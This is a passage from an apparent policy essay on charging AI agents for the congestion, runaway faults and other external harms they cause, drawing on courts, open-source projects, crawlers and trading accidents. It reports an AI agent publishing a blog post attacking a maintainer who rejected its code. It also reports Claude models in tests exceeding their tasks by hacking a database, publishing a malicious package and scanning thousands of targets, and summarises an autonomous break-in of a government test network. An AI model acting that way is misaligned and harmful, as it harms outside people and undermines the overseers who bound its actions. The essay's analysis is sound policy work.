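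Neither debt collection nor weaker enforcement explains the pattern well by itself. If debt collection were the main cause, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell from about 4,650 a year to 3,896. Weaker enforcement may have added to the jump in 2025, but it came too late to explain the three-percentage-point rise the year before. AI is probably the largest single cause, though how much it contributed is uncertain.

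#### More work but no measured delay

The additional cases have made more work for the courts. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and similar steps) per court in their first 180 days than before the arrival of capable AI. Entries per case rose by only 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the number of cases.

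Yet the cases did not take longer. The share that finished within 180 days was about the same as in 2015–2019, and cases with lawyers did not generally slow down either. Courts may have had some spare capacity, or judges and clerks may be working longer hours or giving each filing less attention. Less attention would be a harm from congestion that doesn't appear in waiting times. Steady durations are also weak evidence about the future, because queues can stay short until the load is close to capacity.

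Another cost falls on the people being sued. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a count by the law firm Fisher Phillips in which self-represented employment lawsuits rose by 49% in 2025. An employer pays its lawyers about the same to answer a lawsuit whether the court is busy or quiet. This cost is an externality, but it depends on how many lawsuits are filed, not how close together they arrive, so a volume charge suits it better than a congestion charge. Federal courts already charge a $405 filing fee per lawsuit, which they can waive for people who cannot afford it. The fee does not rise with the number of motions the plaintiff later files.

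### Requests that people are entitled to make

Georgetown Law's strongest objection is to calling these plaintiffs a burden at all, and Shah and Levy's figures give it some support. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, although judges dismissed slightly more. The additional cases do not look noticeably weaker than the earlier ones, and some of these plaintiffs presumably had good claims they could not have brought before.

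Difficult procedures have always kept some people from claiming what they are owed, and the hours that everyone else spends filling in forms benefit nobody, like time spent in the queue for Vickrey's bridge. AI saves those hours. If the service then becomes overloaded, a fee could reduce requests without wasting people's time again. But it would deter people who are short of money instead of those who struggle with paperwork, which is why many jurisdictions forbid fees on welfare applications.

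The charge should include only external costs. Suppose a family is owed $900 in benefits, and its claim causes $60 worth of delay for other applicants. The right charge is at most $60, because the $900 is a transfer from taxpayers to the family and not an external cost. This is true even if the agency had assumed that the family would never apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions makes this kind of assumption when it bases its budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past. When that share rises, officials may feel overwhelmed even if applicants wait no longer than before.

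### Open-source maintainers

The delays are easiest to see in open-source software, where small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, review changes and bug reports from strangers. The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has about 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its security team had seven members in September 2025. The team takes hours to days to assess one report of a possible vulnerability.

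| Period | Security reports to curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day |

The May figure comes from Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), and the October figure comes from the October 24, 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*. If each report took only four hours, ten reports a day would take the team 40 hours of work a day, and only some of its members work on curl full time.

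The reports have also become much better. In 2025, many described flaws that an AI model had invented, and in February 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding real vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that after curl resumed taking reports through the same website in March, they arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% identified a real vulnerability, the same share as before AI. By October, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), the invented reports had practically disappeared and every recent report involved AI. This has not reduced the work, because plausible reports need more careful checking than false ones, which are often quick to dismiss.

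Other contributors bear part of the delay. In the June 5 issue of *Daniel's week*, Stenberg mentions apologizing to them because security reports had left too little time to review their proposed changes. The reports also bring the maintainers long hours and stress. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes how they felt relieved within days and returned to neglected work. Stenberg expected some of the postponed reports to arrive in a rush afterward.

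#### A burst of 45 findings

One episode shows how the rate of reports matters apart from their total. Curl had joined a free service in which the AI company Anthropic scans important open-source programs for security flaws. On November 5, 2026, the service sent a single automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes filing them one by one over several days to soften the impact on the team. The total was still 45, but the maintainers could deal with each day's share before the next arrived. Anthropic could have spaced out the reports automatically, and a load charge would have given it a reason to.

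The right price for these reports is hard to set, however, because they also help people who did not pay for them. The team judged that 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, although only five were vulnerabilities. Each of the 41 took maintainers' time but improved the software for its users. If the benefit to others outweighs the burden on maintainers, the correct charge is negative, as with a bug bounty. A second report of the same flaw takes more of the maintainers' time without adding any benefit, and duplicates have become common because many people run similar tools on the same code.

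#### Code that nobody learned from

The game engine Godot has the same kind of bottleneck for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that AI has made pull requests easier to produce, while the work of reviewing them and the number of reviewers have stayed the same. Some of these pull requests come from agents and others from people submitting AI-written code. The backlog existed before the current agents, but the foundation says it can no longer ignore the problem.

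The Godot Foundation also describes a harm that doesn't depend on how many pull requests are waiting. Reviewers give up their free time partly to teach newcomers who might become maintainers, and they find it demoralizing when their advice goes to a machine. A single AI-written pull request in a quiet week would have the same effect. Godot now bans pull requests from agents and substantial AI-written code. GameMaker, another game engine, adopted the same rules in December, according to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026).

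In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, closed an AI agent's pull request because the project requires a person to take responsibility for each contribution. The maintainers had also set the task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh. Fast agents could use up the limited supply of simple tasks for beginners, so that part of the problem resembles congestion. The harm from the blog post doesn't, because it took only one post to cause it.

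### Job applications

Hiring is only partly like congestion. Recruiters have limited time to read applications, and the New York Times reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 a minute through LinkedIn, over 45% more than a year earlier, partly because of AI. But an employer with too many applications can stop reading them, which a court cannot do.

Suppose an employer reads 100 randomly chosen applications for a job. Each application has a 25% chance of being read if there are 400 applicants, but only a 10% chance if there are 1,000. The applicants crowd one another out, but nobody waits longer, because the employer reads the same number of applications and fills the job just as soon. If all the applicants are equally suitable, any chance a new applicant gains comes entirely from the others, so the extra application achieves nothing overall.

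The load that matters here is the number of applications per job, not per hour. It makes no difference whether 1,000 applications arrive in a day or over a month, as long as the employer chooses among them at the end. An experiment in an online labor market by the economists John Horton and Shoshana Vasserman suggests that some jobs do get too many. They limited the number of applicants, but let employers remove the limit with one click. Applications fell by 11%, with no detectable effect on the chance that the employer hired someone.

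AI also harms hiring by making cover letters less informative, regardless of how many applications employers receive. A carefully written letter used to show that an applicant was able and interested, partly because it took effort. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com and estimated what would happen if letters no longer carried this information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Spacing out applications or reducing their number would not make the letters informative again.

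### Automated crawlers

A crawler is a program that copies web pages by following links, often to collect text for training AI models. Most crawlers are not AI agents, because they don't use a model to choose each step, but an agent that looks something up for its user makes the same kind of request. The bottleneck is the website's servers and internet connection. Software sends these requests itself, so counting them would capture nearly all of the activity, unlike in the government cases.

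Part of the cost still depends on the total amount downloaded. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files in May 2024, which cost more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges, or about 7 cents a gigabyte. A slower crawler that took the same files over a year would have cost about as much. But almost 10 terabytes went out in a single day, which could have crowded out human readers on a smaller site.

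The cost of serving a request also depends on the page requested. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, but requests for obscure pages must travel to its main servers, which costs more. Crawlers read everything, including the obscure pages that people seldom visit. In April 2025 the foundation reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. With a flat price per request, crawlers would pay too little.

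The foundation also described an hour of congestion in December 2024, when former president Jimmy Carter died and many people watched a long video of a 1980 debate on his Wikipedia page. Some of the site's internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. The visitors caused the surge, but crawlers had already taken up much of the spare capacity. They had helped raise traffic for images and video by 50% since the start of the year. A crawler gathering training data could easily have waited an hour, but its owner had no reason to make it wait.

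## Which harms depend on one agent's own speed, and which do not depend on rate?

At a court registry, one agent that sends a hundred filings in an hour delays other people about as much as a hundred people who send one each. An agent's own speed matters differently when it goes wrong and keeps acting until someone stops it, because a faster agent does more damage before anyone can react, even if nobody else is using the service.

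### A model of a runaway agent

A simple illustrative model shows how this harm grows. An agent takes *r* actions per hour, and each has a small chance *p* of starting a fault that makes every later action harmful. Each harmful action costs other people *h* dollars. After *t* hours someone notices, repairs the agent and starts it again.

On average, *pr* faults start per hour, and each leads to *rt* harmful actions. The expected harm per hour is therefore *p* × *h* × *t* × *r*², as long as faults are rare.

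Suppose an agent sends payment reminders for a company. One reminder in 100,000 triggers a fault that sends every later reminder to someone who owes nothing, and each of these reminders wastes $2 worth of time. The supervisor takes half an hour to stop it.

| Reminders per hour | Faults per 1,000 hours | Harm per fault | Expected harm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | $600 | $3.60 |
| 1,200 | 12 | $1,200 | $14.40 |

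Doubling the agent's speed quadruples the harm per hour. Because the faster agent finishes in half the time, the harm per reminder only doubles, from 0.6 cents to 1.2 cents. No volume charge can make the owner's bill equal the expected harm at both speeds, but an own-rate charge of 0.6 cents per reminder at the lower speed and 1.2 cents at the higher speed would.

These prices equal the average harm per action, whereas the correct price at a crowded service is the harm that one more action adds. The two differ because a single owner chooses the agent's speed. Going from 600 to 1,200 reminders an hour adds $10.80 an hour to both the harm and the bill, so the owner has the right incentive.

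#### When speed stops mattering

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each action can start a fault. If faults come from outside instead, for example because an employee occasionally uploads the wrong customer list, a faster agent still does more damage per fault, but it also finishes sooner, which leaves less time for a fault to occur. These effects cancel out, so the harm from a given number of reminders is the same at any speed.

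The second assumption is that stopping the agent takes a fixed amount of time. If software halts the agent after 20 complaints, and a fixed share of the people who get a wrong reminder complain at once, each fault does about the same harm at any speed. If either assumption fails, a volume charge would be enough. An own-rate charge makes sense when the agent's own actions cause the faults and a person has to notice them.

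Making the agent quicker to stop is often better than slowing it down. If the supervisor could stop the agent in three minutes instead of 30, the expected harm would fall by 90%. To get the same reduction for the same amount of work, the agent would have to run at a tenth of the speed. A charge based on speed alone gives the owner no reason to improve supervision, so the charge should be lower for agents that people can stop quickly.

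#### Splitting the work

The owner could also replace the agent that sends 1,200 reminders an hour with ten agents that send 120 each. If a fault affects only the agent in which it starts, the expected harm falls to a tenth, or $1.44 an hour. In general, splitting the work evenly among *n* agents divides the harm by *n*. If each agent paid an own-rate charge, the total charge would correctly fall by the same factor.

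But the ten agents may be copies of one model with the same instructions and the same customer list. If every fault affects all ten at once, the harm stays at $14.40 an hour while the charge still falls to $1.44. If 30% of faults are shared, the harm is about $5.30 an hour. For shared faults, the charge would have to depend on the combined speed of all the copies. One person supervising ten agents may also take longer to notice a problem.

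### Two trading accidents

The best-known case of software acting faster than people could respond is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. According to a joint report by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set it to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of similar size had taken more than five hours.

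High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The futures fell more than 5% in under five minutes. Then an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the futures began to recover. Many companies' shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some briefly traded for a penny.

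The crash is good evidence that a very short stop can help when software reacts to other software, but it is weaker evidence for the model. The algorithm worked as the company had set it to, and the same sale would have done less damage in a calmer market with more buyers, so the sale's effect depended partly on the combined load. How much the sale contributed is also disputed, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake sell orders that day.

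An accident at the stockbroker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, fits the model better. According to the SEC, a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, and the old code on that server kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which caused the same fault there.

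At half the speed, those 45 minutes would probably have cost Knight far less. But Knight bore most of the loss, so it already had a strong reason to prevent such accidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a smaller failure where the same was true. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes for less than they cost. The customers gained what Anthropic lost. An own-rate charge should cover only the harm to outsiders, which can be a small part of a large loss.

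### What is known about AI agents

There is much less evidence about AI agents themselves. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that human oversight can become overloaded before people have time to intervene. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that agents' failures are distinctive because people have fewer chances to step in.

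Some of their observations support the model's assumptions. They write that early errors in long plans compound over every later step, much as the model assumes that a fault spoils all later actions. They also explain why the time needed to catch a fault varies so much between kinds of work. Software errors tend to surface quickly because other programs can test the code, but checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer. An own-rate charge should therefore be higher for an agent that files legal documents than for one that writes and tests code.

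Stopping a fault may also take longer when it passes between organizations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs all the agents, systems in which several organizations share a set of rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. A company can shut down its own agents, but it may have to persuade another company to shut down the agents responding to them.

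This work is an analytical framework with acknowledged gaps in the evidence about how such systems fail. It makes harm from an agent's own speed plausible, but setting a charge would require measuring how often particular kinds of agents develop faults and how long people take to stop them. For now, the best figures come from trading algorithms.

### Harms that one action can cause

Some harms are complete after a single action, such as publishing a patient's medical record. Making the agent wait an hour before its next action would not undo the harm.

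AI companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 that included actions of this kind. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into outside systems on their own, which led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. According to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Anthropic found that one Claude model had gained access to a company's database, another had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third had scanned about 9,000 targets.

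The malicious package needed only one upload to reach all 15 systems, so a charge for speed would have made no difference. The scan consisted of many actions, so a charge or a limit might have slowed it. But scanning a system usually does much less harm than breaking into it.

A price also works only if someone can respond to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which adds a fourth incident, explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The testers did not know that the models' actions were reaching anyone, so they could not have weighed the price of those actions, although an unexpected bill might have alerted them to the mistake.

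An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was a little closer to the runaway agent case. AISI had deliberately given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI described the agents' actions as sustained, so someone watching might have cut them short. AISI has since introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

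These incidents don't show how often ordinary agents do such things. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). At AISI, the rate was more than one in five. Anthropic was reviewing runs that might have had internet access, whereas AISI had switched it on. In both cases, the testers had turned off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's public models have.

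A volume charge could in principle cover rare disasters, but it would reduce the number of actions without making any of them safer. If one action in ten million does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is 10 cents per action, and a careful owner would pay the same 10 cents as a careless one. Making owners pay for the damage they cause gives them a reason to be careful, at least when someone can identify them and they can afford to pay.

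Faivre and Cen suggest that taxes may be a poor way to address violations of people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

### Would a charge deter an attacker?

Someone who uses an agent to break into computers does choose what to spend, so a charge might in theory deter them. In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens.

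The network had strong protections, and AISI had not planted a way in. But other conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking.
- No person or AI system was responding to the attack, although automated protection was running.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended.

The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real organizations' networks, so $168 is not the price of breaking into a typical company. An attacker might need many attempts if the network has active defenders, and much less effort if it is neglected.

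The 2% starting rate for tokens in Representative Casar's bill would add $3.36 to the $168 cost of running the model for one attempt. Whether that deters an attacker depends on what an attempt is worth. If a successful break-in is worth $100,000 to the attacker and one attempt in 100 succeeds, an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A charge would then have to exceed $832, about five times the cost of running the model, to deter it. If only one attempt in 500 succeeds, the average value is $200, and a charge of a little over $32 is enough.

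A 2% tax would deter only attempts worth between $168.00 and $171.36. Better models can easily outweigh such a small increase. The earlier GPT-6 Astra broke into the same network at a median cost of $429, so the newer model cut the cost by $261. A tax of several hundred percent would deter more attackers, but honest users of the same models would have to pay it too.

An own-rate charge would be even easier for an attacker to bear. An attacker in no hurry could run the agent at half speed, and the median attack would take about 31 hours instead of 15. Attackers could also use models that nobody charges for. An AISI analysis described in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* found that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

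### Harms that follow the total

A third group of harms depends on how much AI people use over months or years. Suppose a gas-fired power plant emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and each metric ton emitted does $100 of damage. An agent that uses one kilowatt-hour then causes 4 cents of damage, whether it uses the electricity in a minute or a week.

A volume charge suits this harm, but tokens are a poor basis for it because the emissions from a million tokens depend on the model, the chips and the power source. A carbon tax would account for all three and would also apply to activities other than AI.

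Data centers can raise their neighbors' electricity bills by using a lot of power, or by using less than the utility planned for. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Some of this kind of cost comes from uncertainty about demand. If a utility prepares for demand that never arrives, regulators may let it recover what it spent from other customers. A charge for reserved capacity, like Ohio's, addresses this problem better than a charge on electricity use.

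#### Falk and Tsoukalas's automation tax

Job loss also depends on the total number of tasks that AI takes over. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use a theoretical model to argue for taxing each automated task. In the model, several competing firms choose what share of their work to give to AI. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the saved wages, but the worker then has less to spend on the industry's products, and the firms share the lost sales equally.

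In the paper's example, converted to dollars, a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so the firm saves $70 before the cost of fitting AI into its work. The worker makes up 30% of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by $35. If the industry has seven firms, the one that replaced the worker loses only $5 of this and ignores the $30 lost by the other six.

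A tax of $30 per automated task makes the firm take the whole $35 into account. In this example, each further task is harder to automate than the last. Firms automate 65% of tasks without the tax and 35% with it, and the lower level gives them the highest total profit. A tax on profits would not change their choice, because the decision that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it.

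Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use "automation rate" to mean the share of tasks that are automated, which doesn't depend on how fast an agent works. An agent that does a worker's daily tasks in ten minutes displaces the same worker as one that takes all day. The displacement also doesn't depend on how many tokens the agent uses, so a token tax is only a rough substitute for the tax they propose.

However, the pace of layoffs across the economy could matter. If companies replace workers over 20 years instead of two, more of those workers may find new jobs at similar pay. The correct tax falls as workers recover more of their income and reaches zero if they recover all of it. This is a reason to track layoffs per year rather than the number of actions an agent takes per hour.

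The model probably exaggerates the overall loss to the economy. In its basic version, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so weaker demand only lowers prices. The calculation counts the lower prices as a loss to firms but not as a gain to their customers. Counting both would remove much of the argument that automation makes society poorer overall. Displaced workers would still lose income, which may be enough reason to tax automation and compensate them.

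### Matching harms to charges

| Harm | What drives it | Charge that fits, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at a court, agency or software project | Combined load on the bottleneck | Load charge, or a constant fee per request if the service is always crowded |
| An employer's legal costs from being sued | Number of lawsuits | Volume charge per lawsuit |
| A fault that repeats until a person stops it | The agent's own speed and the time needed to stop it | Own-rate charge, for harm to outsiders only |
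| The same fault in many copies of an agent | Combined speed of the copies | Own-rate charge on all the copies together |
| A break-in, malicious upload or leaked record | Whether one particular action happens | None; security measures and liability fit better |
| Carbon emissions | Total emissions | Volume charge on carbon |
| Power lines built for data centers that use less than planned | Capacity reserved but not used | Charge for reserved capacity |
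| Job loss | Number of tasks automated | Volume charge per automated task; a token tax is a rough substitute |
| Cover letters that no longer show ability | Wide access to AI writing tools | None |

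## What fails when the harm has no location?

A road toll depends on a place. New York's applies to Manhattan south of 60th Street, and its operators rely on that boundary for five things. An AI agent may have an owner in one country, run on computers in a second and contact a service in a third, so a charge on agents would need another way to settle each one.

| What the place settles | New York's toll | A charge on AI agents |
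|---|---|---|
| Which resource is crowded | The streets south of 60th Street | Clear if the agents crowd one service, otherwise not |
| How heavy the load is | Cameras count the vehicles | A service can count its own requests, but an AI company sees only those of its own customers |
| Where to bill | At the boundary, by license plate | At the receiving service or the AI company, though a request has no license plate |
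| Which government collects | New York, through the MTA | Several countries may have a claim |
| Whom to compensate | People who travel in the area, through better transit | Other users of the service, if anyone knows who they are |

Knowing which resource is crowded matters most. Without that, nobody can measure the load or say who suffers from it.

### Ten thousand sites and one court

Suppose a price-comparison agent sends 10,000 requests a minute, one to each of 10,000 online shops. One request a minute barely affects a shop. Meanwhile, 10,000 other agents, running on models from 20 AI companies, each send one request a minute to the same court portal, which can answer only 5,000 a minute. After an hour, 300,000 requests are waiting, and a lawyer who tries to file a document has to wait an hour for a response.

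Both groups send 600,000 requests in that hour. At the invented prices from the earlier example of the night agent and the all-day agent, their owners would owe the following.

| Charge | Price | One agent, 10,000 shops | 10,000 agents, one court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume charge | 0.1 cents per request | $600 | $600 in total |
| Own-rate charge | 0.2 cents per request beyond 600 in an hour | $1,198.80 | $0 |
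| Load charge | 1 cent per request to a crowded service | $0 | $6,000 in total, or 60 cents each |

Only the agent that doesn't crowd anyone pays the own-rate charge. A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because a person clicking through the court's website can easily make one request a minute too.

The AI companies would have trouble even noticing the jam. If each of the 20 companies has 500 of the agents, it sees 500 requests a minute going to the court, among the millions that its customers send elsewhere. To find the jam, each company would have to sort its traffic by destination and share the results with its competitors. The court can see all 10,000 requests in its own records.

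The price-comparison agent could still do harm in other ways. If 5,000 agents like it visit the same shops, each shop gets 5,000 requests a minute. Many of the shops may also rent space on the same servers, so 10,000 web addresses could share one bottleneck that the agent's owner doesn't know about.

Scattered actions also make a runaway agent harder to catch. If a faulty agent sends each shop one odd request a minute, each shop has little reason to investigate. A court that received all the requests would probably notice at once. An own-rate charge for this risk needs an owner to bill, but not a location. The case for the charge is stronger when an agent's actions are spread thinly, because people take longer to stop the agent.

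### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the answer in about 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. That is an average of about 410,000 tokens a second.

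Almost none of this activity reached anyone outside the company. The agents looked things up in a stored copy of the internet, so they put no load on the original websites, and they sent their messages to one another.

A token tax would have applied in full. At $10 per million tokens, the agents' output was worth $1.3 million, so the 2% starting rate in Representative Casar's bill would have come to $26,000. An own-rate charge on tokens would have been higher. But an own-rate charge on actions would have been close to zero, which is right if the purpose is to relieve crowded services.

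The work did use a scarce resource, OpenAI's own computers. The company moved agents off other mathematical problems to put more of them on this one. But this delayed only OpenAI's own work, just as the airline that has an airport to itself delays only its own flights. The electricity did impose costs on others, which depend on the amount used and the capacity reserved.

The agents' work did eventually take up other people's time, because mathematicians had to check the proof. OpenAI reduced that burden by spending another 17 hours on a version that a computer can verify.

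### Carbon dioxide has no location either

A harm with no location can still be priced, so the lack of a location would not by itself make charges on agents fail. Carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, which makes it easier to price. A ton from Texas warms the planet as much as a ton from Poland, so one price per ton is right for both, and nobody has to work out where the gas went.

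Pollutants that harm people nearby are much harder to price. Muller and Mendelsohn (2007), in *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, estimated the correct prices for six of them in the United States. They used a computer model to calculate the total damage from the country's air pollution, then added one ton of one pollutant at one source and ran the model again. The increase in damage was the correct price for a ton from that source. They repeated this about 60,000 times to cover nearly 10,000 sources.

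The prices were hundreds of times higher in cities than in the countryside. For sulfur dioxide alone, a ton emitted in a large eastern city does 50 times as much damage as one emitted in the rural West, according to a Cato Institute summary of the research.

American power plants could still trade sulfur dioxide permits ton for ton. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) estimated in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a later version of the study, that weighting each ton by the damage it does would save between $310 million and $940 million a year. A plant whose emissions do five times as much damage per ton as another's would then need five times as many permits for each ton.

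#### The cost of ignoring place

A uniform price on a local harm can be very wasteful. *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (Tietenberg, 1995) collected studies of the cost of meeting air-quality limits everywhere in a region with permits that ignore location. Using these permits would cost 7% more than the cheapest possible way of meeting the same limits for sulfates in Los Angeles, but 34 times as much for nitrogen dioxide in Chicago.

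A single regional price on emissions is most wasteful when a few large polluters are close to the place with the worst air. The price has to be high enough to make those few cut their emissions sharply, and everyone else in the region then pays the same price for emissions that hardly matter. A token tax high enough to clear the queue at one court would be wasteful in the same way, because it would also restrain every other use of AI.

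A uniform price can be worse than no price. Suppose people want to send 1,000 requests to an idle website, each worth half a cent to its sender and harming nobody. They also want to send 1,000 to a crowded court, each worth 1.5 cents to its sender and causing 2 cents' worth of delay.

| Charge | Requests that people still send | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 2,000 | $0 |
| 1 cent on every request | Only those to the court | −$5 |
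| 2 cents on requests to the court | Only those to the idle website | $5 |

The 1-cent charge equals the average harm per request, yet it stops all the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones. No uniform charge does better than $0 in this example, because any price high enough to protect the court also stops the requests to the idle website.

Ignoring location sometimes does little harm. When the United States phased lead out of gasoline with tradable permits, regulators worried less about local concentrations because the pipelines mixed fuel from different refineries. Tietenberg also reports that planners expected the sulfur dioxide program to cut pollution in the right areas without special rules. Muller and Mendelsohn's estimates suggest that ignoring location still cost a good deal of money, although they include damage to health as well as acid rain.

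A load charge has no basis without a known bottleneck, so it fails when the harm has no location. If an action does equal harm wherever it happens, a volume charge is the right one, and knowing the location wouldn't improve it.

### An address instead of a place

A court portal has no useful position on a map, since its servers could be in another city or country, but a request must specify its web address to reach it. That address can often serve the first three purposes of a location (finding the crowded resource, measuring the load and billing for it).

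An address also removes a difficulty that economists have faced with air pollution since the 1970s. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's suggestion that every external harm could have its own market, defined by the type of harm, who causes it and who suffers it. Each market would then have one buyer and one seller, so competition could not set the price.

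Montgomery's solution was to define permits by where the pollution ends up. As Tietenberg explains, a factory would need separate permits for every location its smoke affects. Muller and Mendelsohn considered this impractical because a firm would have to trade in many markets and understand the weather, atmospheric chemistry and other firms' emissions.

Both problems are smaller for agents. A request goes to the address its sender chose, so there is no need to model where it will go, as there is with factory smoke that may drift over a hundred towns. Software can also routinely trade in thousands of tiny markets, which would overwhelm a factory's staff.

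Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue more generally that agents could make markets practical that used to take too much effort. They expect websites to offer agents separate entrances with prices that software can read. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for other companies' websites, offers an early version called pay-per-crawl that lets a site's owner charge agents for crawling its pages. Shahidi and colleagues see a Pigouvian logic in this charge. However, a profit-seeking owner may charge more than the harm the agents cause.

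#### When the address is not the bottleneck

Court clerks receive documents by post and email as well as through the portal. If the clerks are the bottleneck, a charge on the portal alone may only move filings to the post, where they could take longer to process. Similarly, one volunteer may maintain three software projects at separate web addresses. Each project gets a manageable number of bug reports, but together the reports fill the volunteer's week.

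A government portal might accept both passport applications, which idle clerks could handle the same day, and disability claims, which wait for months. A single price for the portal would be too high for the passport applications and too low for the disability claims. The price should depend on the queue for each group of workers, but only someone inside the agency can see those queues.

Misjudging the harm weakens the argument for varying the price at all. In *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, Fowlie and Muller (2019) find that prices that vary with damage always improve welfare if the regulator has perfect information, but may not if its information is imperfect. An agency that misjudges its bottleneck could charge most for the service with the shortest queue. A load charge therefore suits a portal with a reliable count of waiting cases much better than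 one whose managers have to guess the number.

### Harms with no address

Some harms have no specific location. When AI makes false but convincing articles cheap to produce, people may lose trust in public information generally. Faivre and Cen write that people then spend time and money checking what they read, and also have to correct decisions they based on something false. These harms are spread over millions of readers, and it is hard to trace any of them to a particular article or company.

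Lost trust resembles carbon dioxide in that the harm has no location, but it is harder to price by volume. A carbon price can be set per ton because every ton of carbon dioxide is equivalent. A million tokens might be one programmer's work for an afternoon, which nobody else ever reads, or 2,000 short articles about an invented vaccine scandal, and a token tax would charge the same for both. A charge on each false article would match the harm more closely, but someone would have to decide what is false and how many people it misled.

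A flaw that many systems share also has no single location, but for a different reason. Suppose 10,000 clinics use agents to schedule appointments, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the agents fail independently, about 100 clinics have trouble each day, and hardly ever more than 140. If they all depend on the same model and fail together, nothing goes wrong on most days, but about one day in 100 all 10,000 clinics lose their schedules. The average number of failures is the same, but the harm is much greater because technicians who can help 100 clinics a day cannot help 10,000.

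This does resemble congestion in one way. The more clinics already rely on a model, the more a further clinic adds to the damage of a shared failure. In theory, a charge could rise with the number of users who depend on the same model instead of the number of requests to the same service. Neither an agent's speed nor its total token use would measure that dependence.

Such a charge would have serious faults. It would be highest for the most popular models, which may be popular because they fail less often. It also would not account for a flaw in software that several AI companies use, since each company's market share might be small. Requiring clinics to keep a way of working without the agent would probably do more good.

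### Which country may charge?

A location also determines which government collects the charge. Suppose a person in Brazil uses an American company's agent, the model runs in a Norwegian data center, and the agent files hundreds of claims with a German social court.

| Country | What it could charge for | Connection to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The purchase of the AI service | Can influence the user, but does not suffer the delay |
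| United States | The AI company's revenue | Can influence the company, but does not suffer the delay |
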